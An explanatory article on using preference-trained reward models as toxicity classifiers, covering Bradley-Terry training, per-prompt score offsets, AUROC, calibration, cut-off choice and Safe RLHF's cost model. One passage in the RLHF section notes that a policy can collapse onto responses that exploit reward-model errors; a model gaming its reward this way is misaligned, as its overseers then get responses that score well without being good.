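# Preference-trained reward models as classifiers, and how they are compared with reference models

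## Reward models, toxicity labels and reference models

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a text, or a response to a prompt, and returns a single number. Developers train it on records of people choosing between two texts, so that the texts people prefer get higher scores. They usually use these scores in place of human judgments when training a language model. They can also use the reward model as a yes-or-no classifier by flagging every text that scores below a chosen cut-off.

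Researchers often test reward models as classifiers on toxicity. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, describe Perspective API, a free scoring tool from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, as the de facto standard for measuring toxicity. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. A reward model for this purpose gives less toxic texts higher scores, so the classifier flags texts with low scores. To evaluate such a classifier, its builders can compare its flags with people's judgements or with the flags of a second reward model that they already trust.

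### From choices to scores

Preference-trained reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a record of which one a person preferred. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers collect them. Labellers see a prompt and usually two responses, and pick one. Some projects also ask how strongly they prefer it, or have them rank four or more responses at once. The developers then convert the answers into trios of prompt, chosen response and rejected response.

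People find it easier to compare two texts than to grade one. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the example of a rater who cannot say whether a response deserves a reward of 7.3 or 8.1 but can confidently choose the safer of two. Jigsaw reported much the same about toxicity. Judges rarely find it easy to decide whether a single comment is toxic without context, and each may have a personal threshold, but choosing the more toxic of two comments is much easier. Jigsaw also noted that when neither comment is toxic, people often pick at random. Comparisons therefore provide a lot of information about pairs in which one comment is clearly toxic, but very little about pairs of harmless texts. Zhao also warns that the reward model may learn only coarse distinctions if the rejected responses are all obviously bad, and that the labels get noisy if the two responses are nearly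 alike.

To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B), through the logistic function:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 2 and B scores 0, the difference is 2, e^(−2) is about 0.135, and the probability that A is preferred is 1/1.135, or 0.88. Equal scores give 0.5. Scores of 7 and 5 also give 0.88 because the formula uses only the difference between scores, so the scores have no natural zero point.

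The reward model is typically a copy of a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. It is trained to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty on each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. For the pair above, the penalty is 0.13 if the person preferred A and 2.13 if the person preferred B. Training pushes on the score gap in proportion to the probability the model gave to the other choice, which is 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second. Most of the correction therefore goes to pairs the model ranks wrongly, and hardly any goes to pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

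The finished reward model then goes into reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model, called the policy in this setting, writes responses to a stream of prompts. The reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), shifts the policy towards the responses that scored well. With no brake, this can collapse onto a narrow set of high-scoring responses that exploit errors in the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference policy. For a response y to a prompt x, the quantity that training tries to raise on average is

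r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy give to the response, and β sets the price of drift. Zhao derives the best policy under this objective: take the reference policy's probability for each response, multiply it by e^(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose two responses start out equally likely and score 2 and 0. With β at 1, the better one ends up about 7 times as likely as the other; with β at 0.5, about 55 times. All of this needs only the differences between scores. At no point does anyone need a verdict on whether a single response is acceptable.

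### The score as a classifier

The most direct use of a classifier is filtering. A developer can set a cut-off to catch unsafe responses, as Meta did with the safety reward model behind Llama 2, or can clean a corpus before training a model on it. Perspective API has often been used to clean training data, although Jigsaw trained it on labelled comments, not preference pairs. Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that use or study the tool and found 29 that filtered pretraining data with it. Mistakes at that stage are hard to undo. Perspective API flags African-American English and LGBTQIA+ content too often, so a filter built on it removes a disproportionate amount of such text, and a model trained on the remainder has less of it to learn from.

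Another reason to use a cut-off is that it turns scores into rates, and a rate is what most people have in mind when they ask how toxic a system is. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) had five language models write 25 continuations for each of a large set of prompts, and counted how often at least one of the 25 reached a Perspective score of 0.5. For GPT-3 this happened with 87 per cent of the toxic prompts and 50 per cent of the non-toxic ones. A stricter or looser cut-off would have given different figures for the same continuations.

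Classification can also reveal what a reward model has learned. RewardBench, the benchmark by Lambert and colleagues, measures pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. Random guessing would score 50 per cent. This test is close to the task reward models are trained on. Sorting single texts into toxic and non-toxic is a different test, and an auditor may care about it more. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) applies it to recovered reward models, inferred from the outputs of language models trained to be less toxic. The paper presents the method as an auditing tool. If a developer has trained a system against toxicity, the recovered score should separate toxic text from harmless text, and if it doesn't, something may have gone wrong in the training.

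### Human labels and reference reward models

Human labels are people's direct judgements of whether a text is toxic. Comparing a classifier with them shows whether it is right, to the extent that the labels are. A reference reward model is a second reward model that the researcher treats as the standard. Comparing a classifier with it shows whether the two models agree, which they can do even when both are wrong. If people labelled a comment toxic, and the tested model flags it but the reference model does not, the tested model is correct according to the labels but is counted as wrong when compared with the reference model.

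Labels cost money and cover a fixed set of texts, while a reference model can score any text, including new chatbot output. For some questions, the reference model is also the right target. Joselowitz and colleagues trained language models with a toxicity classifier as the source of reward, then tried to recover that reward from what the language models wrote. If the aim is to find out what the training rewarded, the recovered model should reproduce the classifier's mistakes as well as its correct judgments. They compared their recovered models with both the labels and the original classifier, which they call the "ground truth" reward model even though it misjudges some texts too.

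Reference models in this literature were often not trained on preference pairs. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) takes its ground-truth reward from a public classifier, which was trained on about 2 million examples from Jigsaw's toxic comment data, according to PromptLayer's *roberta_toxicity_classifier* page. Hugging Face's *ToxicityModel* was trained on toxic and non-toxic examples so that its output could serve as a reward or penalty in RLHF. Joselowitz and colleagues flip the sign of their classifier's output so that less toxic text gets a higher reward. Unlike a model trained only on comparisons, these classifiers learned from examples labeled toxic and non-toxic.

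Human labels have weaknesses too. Jigsaw took a majority vote to handle raters' different thresholds for toxicity, and conceded to critics that this discards information. Lambert and colleagues report that accuracy on some older preference data sets, where annotators choose between texts, tops out between 60 and 70 per cent because annotators disagree. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, while its annotation scheme accepted either one. They also point out that benchmark labels for toxicity usually come from the scheme that produced Perspective API's own training data. High agreement with those labels therefore shows that the tool follows the scheme, but doesn't show whether the scheme captures toxicity.

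### The word "reference"

This literature uses the word "reference" in several unrelated ways. A reference reward model scores texts and serves as a standard of comparison. The reference policy is the frozen language model in the RLHF penalty. It assigns probabilities to responses and is not used to judge toxicity.

The two are easy to confuse because researchers often call the frozen reference policy the "reference model". Lambert and colleagues do so when they discuss direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A policy trained this way can still act as a reward model. Its score for a response is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the trained policy and its probability under the reference policy, plus a term that is the same for every response to that prompt. A researcher might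 therefore need the reference policy to compute a DPO model's scores before comparing them with those of a reference reward model.

In medical testing, a reference standard is the best available method for establishing whether a patient has a condition. For example, doctors might judge a cheaper scan against a biopsy. Sensitivity and specificity, the usual measures of a diagnostic test, require such a standard. For toxicity, human labels serve as an imperfect standard. A reference reward model would need evidence that it is accurate before it could serve as one.

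### The Jigsaw and RealToxicityPrompts data sets

The Jigsaw data are human-labelled comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. An early release, *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, covers more than 100,000 comments from the English edition. Several crowd workers, recruited through Crowdflower, judged each comment as a toxic or a healthy contribution. The annotations for Jigsaw's public Kaggle competitions also covered subtypes, which TensorFlow's catalogue lists as severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults and identity attacks. One comment can have several of these labels. The name "Jigsaw" is ambiguous because Jigsaw based another competition on about 2 million comments from the Civil Comments platform.

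Joselowitz and colleagues used a small, balanced sample of 1,000 toxic and 1,000 non-toxic sentences, with 750 of each for training and the remaining 500 for testing. Toxic text is much rarer online than in this sample, which affects how well some results carry over to ordinary use.

RealToxicityPrompts takes its labels from Perspective API, an automated tool that scores text for toxicity. Gehman and colleagues used it because they had far more text to score than people could label. They scored sentences from a large collection of web pages linked from Reddit and drew 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, for 100,000 in all. They then cut each sentence in half to make a prompt and a continuation, scored the halves separately, and labelled a prompt toxic if it scored above 0.5. That gave 21,744 toxic prompts and 77,272 non-toxic ones. As a check, three of them judged 100 web documents by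 hand. They agreed with the tool 88 per cent of the time, and their judgements had a correlation of 0.83 with its scores. On 100 texts written by the language model GPT-2, agreement was 80 per cent and the correlation was 0.65. The samples are small, but agreement was weaker on machine-written text, which is what people use the data set to study.

It is also unclear what a score of 0.5 means. Gehman and colleagues read the score as a probability of toxicity because Jigsaw had calibrated it. Hartmann and colleagues object that the calibration assumes half the texts are toxic. If they are right, a score of 0.5 means a 50 per cent probability of toxicity only when that assumption holds. If a tenth of the texts were toxic, and the toxic and non-toxic texts otherwise looked the same as before, the same score would mean a probability of 10 per cent.

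Perspective API's toxicity labels also changed over time. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the same prompts in February 2023, after Jigsaw had retrained the tool. The number of prompts labelled toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46 per cent, though Pozzobon and colleagues give 49. When they rescored the outputs of 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark, one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd on the share of outputs flagged as toxic. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the tool's last day of service. Hartmann and colleagues have archived its scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 data sets, so some old labels will remain available, but nobody will be able to score new texts with Perspective.

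The two data sets have some origins in common. Perspective API, which supplied the RealToxicityPrompts labels, was trained partly on Wikipedia comments. Patel and colleagues' ground-truth classifier was trained on Jigsaw's data, and they took their training prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, keeping those with a Perspective score above 0.3. A reference model, the prompts and the test labels can thus all derive from one company's annotation work. Hartmann and colleagues note that a model that inherits Perspective API's errors does well on benchmarks labelled by Perspective API, because the labels contain the same errors.

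## What a score learned from comparisons says about a single text

Training on preference pairs depends only on the difference between the two scores in each pair. A classifier has to score unrelated texts on one scale and apply a single threshold to all of them. A model can therefore rank pairs very well and still produce scores that classify individual texts poorly.

### What the pairwise loss leaves open

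The simplest reward model is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and the response, plus a constant. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note that fitting the Bradley–Terry model then amounts to ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. Suppose one feature counts insults, and the chosen response has none while the rejected one has two. The difference is −2, and the regression learns a negative weight for insults. The subtraction cancels the constant. It also cancels every feature of the prompt alone, such as its length, because the two responses share a prompt. The data therefore cannot determine the constant or the weights on those features. Replacing the weighted sum with a neural network allows more complicated scores, but the model is still fitted to the difference between the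 two responses' scores.

The general proof takes one line. Let f be any function of the prompt x, and add it to the score, so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x). For two responses y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt,

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + f(x) − r(x, y₂) − f(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

Adding the same amount f(x) to the score of every response to a prompt x doesn't change the gap between any two responses, so the predicted probability, the loss and the pairwise accuracy also stay the same. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) contrasts this with training on ratings, where the loss penalizes a model that predicts 8 when the rating is 3, so the ratings fix the level of the scores for each prompt. RLHF doesn't reveal the shift either, because the extra factor e^(f(x)/β) in the formula for the best policy is the same for every response to a prompt and cancels when the probabilities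 are normalized.

Comparisons between replies to the same prompt determine only the differences between their scores, so adding the same amount to every score for a prompt fits the comparisons equally well. If that amount is the same for every prompt, all the scores shift together, so they have no natural zero unless the developers add labels to set one, as they do for cost models. Lambert and colleagues found that few of the reward models they tested had scores centred on zero. If the amount differs between prompts, the scores for one prompt shift relative to those for another, so a reply that scores +4 under one prompt may be more toxic than a reply that scores −3 under another.

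Such an offset can easily arise with DPO models. When Lambert and colleagues compare two responses to a prompt, they leave out a term that is the same for every response to that prompt. This is harmless in a comparison, where the term would cancel. But without it, each prompt's scores have a different unknown offset, which matters if a single cut-off is applied to all of them.

This is less of a problem for stand-alone texts. Jigsaw's judges compared comments that had no prompt, so the offset f is a single constant. If the comparisons link all the comments, the comments share a scale and only its zero point is unknown. Comparing responses to different prompts would help in the same way, because f(x₁) − f(x₂) would not cancel. Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in the usual practice of comparing only responses to the same prompt.

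### Two prompts and four replies

Suppose a reward model gives these scores to a polite and a toxic reply under each of two prompts:

| | Polite reply | Toxic reply |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | +6 | +4 |
| Prompt B | −3 | −5 |

The polite reply scores higher in both pairs, so pairwise accuracy is 100 per cent. AUROC compares every polite reply with every toxic one, including those under other prompts, which gives four comparisons. The polite reply at +6 scores higher than both toxic replies, while the polite reply at −3 scores higher than the toxic one at −5 but lower than the one at +4. The polite reply scores higher in three of the four comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.75.

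No cut-off classifies all four replies correctly. A cut-off of +5 flags both toxic replies but also flags the polite reply that scored −3. A cut-off of −4 leaves both polite replies unflagged but misses the toxic reply that scored +4. Any cut-off between −3 and +4 makes both mistakes.

Subtracting 9 from both scores under prompt A moves them to −3 and −5, level with those under prompt B. AUROC rises to 1, and a cut-off of −4 classifies every reply correctly. Each pair still has a gap of 2 and a loss of 0.13, so there is no reason in the training data to prefer this version to the original.

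The result can get worse with more prompts. If each of N prompts has one polite and one toxic reply, and scores differ much more between prompts than between the two replies to the same prompt, AUROC falls to 1/2 + 1/(2N). For 100 prompts that is 0.505, barely better than guessing, even though pairwise accuracy is still 100 per cent.

AUROC can fall below chance when the proportion of toxic replies differs between prompts. Suppose a hostile prompt draws nine toxic replies and one polite one, a friendly prompt draws nine polite replies and one toxic one, and the hostile prompt's offset is high enough that all its replies outscore all the friendly prompt's. Even if the model ranks the replies to each prompt correctly, it ranks only 19 of the 100 pairs of polite and toxic replies correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.19.

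### Why real models often do better

The pairwise loss allows large arbitrary offsets but does not encourage them. A single network scores every prompt and response, so what it learns about insults from the pairs under one prompt also lowers the scores of insults under other prompts. In the logistic regression above, training does not change the weights on prompt-only features, so they keep their initial values.

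Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether the offsets in real models are noise. They used six reward models, three trained on pairs and three on ratings, to score four responses to each of 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a data set in which people rated helpfulness from 0 to 4. They kept the 30 per cent of responses with the highest scores across all prompts. The average rating of the kept responses was 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the model. Random selection would have given 2.83, and selection by the ratings themselves would have given 3.73.

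Next they estimated each prompt's offset from the average score of twelve separately generated responses, and subtracted it. This made the selection worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, when it should have improved the selection if the offsets were noise. The drops for the three pair-trained models were 0.15, 0.26 and 0.33. Their offsets evidently held information about which prompts had good responses, even though the pairwise loss does not require it. The test concerned helpfulness, so it is only indirect evidence about toxicity.

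In the same experiments, most of the gap between the models' selections and the best possible one came from misjudging prompts relative to each other, which accounted for 0.36 to 0.48 rating points. Errors in ordering the responses to a single prompt accounted for no more than 0.06. On a second data set, HelpSteer2, people's average ratings hardly differed between prompts, yet 34 to 64 per cent of the variation in the models' scores was between prompts. For five of the six models, a cut-off that kept 30 per cent of responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 46 to 60 per cent of those in HelpSteer2. The responses in the two sets came from different sources, so some of that increase may reflect better responses in HelpSteer2.

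A developer who chooses a filter by pairwise accuracy can pick the worse model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained matched small models with two losses, only one of which included each prompt's average rating. At the larger of two sizes, the models trained without that rating ordered pairs slightly better, at 76.1 per cent against 75.3, but selected responses that people had rated 0.12 points lower.

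In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on chatbot users' reactions, graded into four levels of satisfaction. In a test closer to classification, they measured how well it separated 948 single responses into those users had received well and those they had received badly. Its AUROC was clearly higher than that of several pair-trained models, but it had an advantage because the test labels came from much the same process as its training labels. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran it on HelpSteer, its selection averaged 3.24, no better than the other models' selections.

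### Why benchmark scores are not error rates

RewardBench's safety section has 740 prompts and tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. On its subset about offensive requests, ArmoRM, the top model in Lambert and colleagues' paper, scored a refusal above an offensive response in 97 per cent of pairs. This figure cannot be read as a toxicity classifier's sensitivity, which is the share of offensive responses that fall below a fixed cut-off, because the benchmark sets no cut-off. In the two-prompt example, the model ranked every pair correctly, but any cut-off that accepted both polite replies caught at most half of the toxic ones.

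One subset contains 250 harmless questions that include alarming words, and the model should score an answer above a refusal. ArmoRM does so 87.2 per cent of the time. Neither the answer nor the refusal needs to be toxic, so the result reflects a preference for answering over refusing. It does not measure specificity, the share of harmless texts that a toxicity filter would leave alone.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder than the original benchmark but has the same structure. The model must pick the best of four responses, which lowers the score for guessing from 50 to 25 per cent. Each of the 450 safety items has one response that declines the request and three that comply. The best models in the paper get about 97 per cent. Adding f(x) to all four scores would change none of these results. One section, on questions with several right answers, also uses the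 size of the scores. To do well on it, a model must separate right answers from wrong ones by more than the spread among the right ones. Both quantities are differences between scores for the same prompt, so f(x) cancels there too.

To measure sensitivity and specificity, a researcher would have to pool single texts from all the prompts, label each one, choose a cut-off score and count the errors.

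### Calibrating reward scores

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. When a model calibrated on pairs gives a response an 88 per cent chance of being preferred, people prefer it 88 per cent of the time. Calibration on single texts means that, among texts given a 30 per cent chance of being toxic, 30 per cent are toxic. Pairwise training pushes a model towards calibrated probabilities for pairs but provides no target for single texts.

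Reward models are trained on comparisons, and most current work on them also studies pairs or rankings. Peng and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the score gaps in half of a set of benchmark pairs and tested it on the other half. Their model's confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 2.76 percentage points on average, compared with 8.81 for ArmoRM. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) found that better-calibrated reward models strongly tend to be more accurate on benchmarks, though there are exceptions. In tests of the Alignment Auditor, a method for inferring rewards from a language model's outputs, pairwise probabilities were better calibrated than single-text ones.

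One remedy is to collect labelled texts and fit a curve that turns each score into a probability of toxicity. This gives the scores a meaningful zero, but it can't correct offsets between prompts, because a curve that always falls as the reward rises keeps the texts in the same order. In the two-prompt example, the toxic reply at +4 would still get a lower estimated toxicity than the polite reply at −3, and AUROC would stay at 0.75.

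A correction for offsets has to use the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried several, including a formula with separate weights for the prompt's average score and each response's distance from that average. None clearly beat the raw scores on new prompts. The best gained 0.02 rating points, which was within the margin of error. In their experiments, adding average ratings to the training data worked better than correcting the scores afterwards.

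### Which property the score measures

A well-calibrated score with no offsets could still measure the wrong thing, because people prefer one response to another for many reasons. Suppose their choices follow the sum 3 × helpfulness − 2 × toxicity. A useful answer that contains an insult, with a value of 1 on both, scores 1. A polite refusal, with 0 on both, scores 0. A reward model that reproduced these choices perfectly would rank the insulting answer higher.

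*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that a score can fit raters' choices well and still rank a worse response above a better one. If raters favour familiar formats or short answers, Bradley–Terry scores can represent that bias exactly, so the fitted score includes it. When the bias is stronger than the difference in quality that raters noticed, the worse response gets the higher score.

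Preferred responses are sometimes toxic themselves. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, used Perspective API to score the toxicity of about 100,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH data, a widely used set of choices about helpfulness and harmlessness. It scored 8.6 per cent of the rejected responses and 5.7 per cent of the chosen ones above 0.5. Each pair has one chosen and one rejected response, so people had preferred about 40 per cent of the responses that scored above 0.5. Perspective API makes mistakes, and in some pairs both responses may have been toxic. Even so, a model trained on these choices gets only a weak signal against toxicity.

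One pair from the same data shows how this can happen. A user asks for a prank to play on a nerd at school. The rejected reply suggests filling the victim's locker with dog poop, and the chosen one suggests tricking a gullible person out of their wallet or phone. The comparison can record that somebody thought one reply was less bad, but not that both were unacceptable.

Oprea and Bâra (2026), who discuss this pair in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, also tested what reward models miss in the HH data. When they gave a text-only model a toxicity score for each response as an extra input, its pairwise accuracy rose from 72 to 78 per cent and its AUC from 0.74 to 0.80. This AUC measures how well the model predicts which response people chose, not how well it detects toxicity. Toxicity helped most of the four features they tried, which suggests that the text-only score had not fully captured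 it. It is somewhat puzzling, though, that adding response length also raised the AUC by 0.03, since chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. Oprea and Bâra attribute such gains to interactions between the features and the text.

A reward model trained only to favour helpfulness can give almost no weight to whether a text is offensive. UltraRM-13b, which Lambert and colleagues describe as such a model, scored the refusal above the offensive response in only 21 per cent of RewardBench's pairs on offensive requests.

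Reward models can also err in the other direction and penalise text for mentioning something offensive. *HARM* (Vecchi, Britto and colleagues, 2026) studied explanations of why a social media post is hateful. Language models wrote one explanation from the post alone, a second with a label for how offensive the post was, and a third that also drew on notes about the targeted group and the stereotype. Across 200 posts, people on average ranked the version with the notes highest. For offensive posts, they preferred it to the version with only the label 59 per cent of the time. Two general-purpose reward models, ArmoRM and URM, agreed with that order in only 28 and 23 per cent of cases respectively. Sanitised explanations received rewards 37 per cent higher on average.

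A reward model used as a toxicity classifier could raise false alarms. An explanation that names a racist stereotype in order to criticise it shares vocabulary with racist text, and its reward could be low enough to fall below the cut-off and flag it as toxic. For ArmoRM and URM, the cause is probably training data that favour safe-sounding language. It is not the pairwise loss, because both models learned from ratings.

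### Preference data for one property

Researchers can collect preferences about the specific property they want to measure, rather than about overall quality. Jigsaw asked judges which of two comments was more toxic. For explanations of hate speech, Vecchi and colleagues kept ArmoRM's ratings of separate qualities, such as coherence, and trained a small add-on to weigh them differently, using pairs of explanations with the better-informed one ranked higher. Agreement with the intended ranking of the two best-informed versions rose from 28 to 79 per cent.

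The improvement required 370,788 machine-written explanations and is narrower than it looks. Vecchi and colleagues assigned the preferences by rule, according to how much information the writer model had, and people did not follow that rule closely. Their full ranking of the three versions matched it for only 21 per cent of offensive posts, when random ranking would match it for 17 per cent. The 79 per cent figure therefore shows that the model learned the rule, but people's judgements show only a tendency to agree with it. Vecchi and colleagues have not shown that the method works outside hate speech.

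Data meant to improve one property can also damage another. Peng and colleagues noticed that some users complained when a chatbot rightly refused a harmful request, so their data counted good refusals as bad responses. They corrected 572 of the 186,000 labels, or 0.3 per cent. The model's accuracy then rose from 28.5 to 90.4 per cent on pairs where it should favour a refusal, but fell from 97.0 to 72.0 per cent on pairs where it should favour a helpful answer to a normal prompt, because it now favoured refusals too often.

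Comparing texts only on toxicity still doesn't determine what a score of zero means. If every judge answered Jigsaw's question perfectly, a model could learn to rank comments from most to least toxic. But its scores would fit the judges' answers equally well with 5 added to each, and the answers would not show where in the ranking the toxic comments end.

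## Choosing the cut-off that turns a score into a yes-or-no answer

The simplest method is to flag every text that scores below zero. A developer with labelled texts can instead tune the cut-off on them, or use them to convert scores into probabilities of toxicity. The developer can also use the labels in training, so that zero becomes the boundary between safe and unsafe texts.

### Zero, and cut-offs tuned on labelled texts

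Classification software usually has a default cut-off. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a tutorial for the Python library scikit-learn, gives it as a probability of 0.5 or a score of 0, and warns that neither is likely to be the best choice. Both are at least reasonable starting points for a model trained on labels. In a reward model trained only on pairs, however, zero is arbitrary, so a filter that uses it might flag most texts or almost none.

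To tune a cut-off, the developer scores a set of labelled texts, tries a range of values and keeps the one with the best result. Suppose there are eight texts, three of them toxic:

| Reward | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic? | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no |

A cut-off of 0 misses the toxic text that scores 0.5 and raises a false alarm on the harmless text that scores −1. Lowering the cut-off to −1.5 removes the false alarm, and raising it to 0.75 removes the miss. Either change leaves one mistake instead of two, so the choice depends on whether a miss or a false alarm does more harm.

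The scikit-learn tutorial tunes a classifier that predicts which loan applicants are bad risks, and counts approving a bad risk as five times as costly as refusing a good one. On test data, the total cost was 232 with the default cut-off of 0.5 and 134 with the tuned one. When the developers tuned the cut-off on the model's training data instead, a wide range of cut-offs appeared to have almost no cost, because the model had already fitted those labels.

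Labelled texts are often too scarce to set any aside. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), which concerns accepting a language model's answers automatically when its confidence is high enough, uses ten-fold cross-validation instead. The researchers split the data into ten parts, found the lowest cut-off that met an accuracy target on nine of them, and measured the share of answers it accepted on the tenth. They repeated this for each part and averaged the shares. If no cut-off met the target, they counted that part's share as zero in the average.

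### From scores to probabilities

Platt scaling fits a logistic curve to the labels. When a higher reward means less toxic, the curve is

P(toxic) = 1 / (1 + e^(a × r + b))

where r is the reward, and the developer picks the a and b that make the labels most probable. If a is 0.8 and b is 1, a text with a reward of −1.25 has a 50 per cent chance of being toxic, and one with a reward of 1.5 has a 10 per cent chance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends adding a calibration step before using reward scores for safety gating, which means deciding whether to let a response through.

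The curve doesn't reorder the texts, so its advantage over a tuned cut-off is that the cut-off is easier to change. If a mistake becomes more or less serious, the developer can move the cut-off without using the labels again. The curve has to take the score of a single text, because one fitted to the gap between two responses' scores, like the curve from Peng and colleagues, gives no cut-off for either response.

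### The cost rule

Once a text has a probability p of being toxic, the costs of the two kinds of mistake determine whether to flag it. Let c_FP be the cost of a false alarm and c_FN the cost of a missed toxic text, and suppose correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. Leaving the text alone has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

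(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN

Collecting the terms in p gives c_FP < p × (c_FP + c_FN), so the developer should flag when

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a missed toxic text as a loss of 9, the probability cut-off is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. For a text with a 15 per cent chance of being toxic, the expected loss is 0.85 from flagging it and 1.35 from leaving it alone, so the filter should flag it even though it is probably harmless. At 5 per cent, the expected losses are 0.95 and 0.45, so the filter should leave it alone. On the Platt curve above, lowering the probability cut-off from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the reward cut-off from −1.25 to 1.5.

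*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general rule in which correct decisions can have costs too. Suppose every flagged comment goes to a moderator, whose time costs 1 whether or not the comment is toxic, and a missed toxic comment costs 9. Flagging a comment costs 1 and leaving it alone costs an expected 9p, so the cut-off is 1/9 instead of 1/10. The difference is small here, but such costs are easy to get wrong. The loan data in the scikit-learn tutorial come with a cost table that Elkan had criticised as incoherent, because it assigns no cost to refusing a bad applicant but a positive cost to refusing a good one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. The tutorial also gives the theoretical cut-off for its 5-to-1 costs as 1/5, but the rule gives 1/6.

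The rule needs probabilities that are right for the texts the filter will be used on. Suppose a developer fits the curve on a balanced sample, like the one Joselowitz and colleagues used, and runs the filter on a forum where one comment in ten is toxic. If toxic and harmless comments are otherwise alike in both places, the odds of toxicity on the forum are a ninth of those the curve gives. A comment at 0.1 on the curve then has odds of 1 to 81 instead of 1 to 9, so its real probability of being toxic is about 1.2 per cent. A filter that flagged everything above 0.1 would raise far too many false alarms. The right cut-off on this curve is 0.5, which corresponds to a real probability of 10 per cent on this forum.

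Some developers try to account for one kind of error being worse than the other by changing the proportions of toxic and harmless texts in the training data. Elkan argues that this has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree classifiers, and recommends training on the data as they are and weighting the errors by seriousness afterwards. If a classifier ranks examples well but gives poor probabilities, Elkan advises finding the cut-off by experiment.

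### Safe RLHF's cost model

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) builds the cut-off into the training of its cost model. The model's score C rises with harm, and a response counts as unsafe when C is above zero. Labellers first marked each response as safe or unsafe, and could call it safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked responses to the same prompt by harmlessness, and separately by helpfulness.

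For each pair, let y_w be the more harmful response and y_l the less harmful one. The sign s is +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe, and σ is the logistic function. The loss is

−log σ(C(y_w) − C(y_l)) − log σ(s_w × C(y_w)) − log σ(s_l × C(y_l))

The pairwise term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss on the two scores, with the more harmful response in place of the preferred one. Each sign term depends on one response's score and is small when that score is well on the correct side of zero.

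Suppose an unsafe response scores 1.5 and a safe one scores −1. The pairwise term is 0.08 and the sign terms are 0.20 and 0.31, for a total loss of 0.59. Adding 3 to both scores leaves the pairwise term at 0.08 and lowers the unsafe response's sign term to 0.01. But the safe response now scores 2, so its sign term rises to 2.13 and the total loss rises to 2.22. If the model were trained only on pairs, this shift would not change the loss.

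Dai and colleagues show that the sign terms are also comparisons. They imagine a response y0 exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe, with a cost of zero. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a response y is more harmful than y0 is σ(C(y) − 0), or σ(C(y)). The sign term raises this probability when y is unsafe. When y is safe, it instead raises the probability that y0 is more harmful than y, which is σ(0 − C(y)), or σ(−C(y)). Nobody has to write y0, because the label already records which side of the boundary a response falls on. Since y0 has a cost of zero under every prompt, it also fixes the offsets between prompts that ordinary comparisons leave undetermined.

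The cost model trained on data from all three rounds of the project ranked 70 per cent of test pairs correctly and put 86 per cent of responses on the correct side of zero. Dai and colleagues then trained a language model to be helpful while requiring the average cost of its responses, plus an adjustable safety margin, to stay at or below zero. Individual responses could still fail, since with no margin, costs of −5, −5 and +4 would meet the requirement. When they replaced the cost model's output with that of a plain safety classifier, the language model's harmlessness improved much less.

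### Can comparisons push a safe response over the line?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object that the two kinds of term can conflict. When both responses in a pair are safe, the pairwise term still raises the cost of the slightly worse one. A prompt with k responses has k labels but k(k − 1)/2 possible pairs, so they argue that with enough responses the comparisons outweigh the labels and a safe response gets a positive cost.

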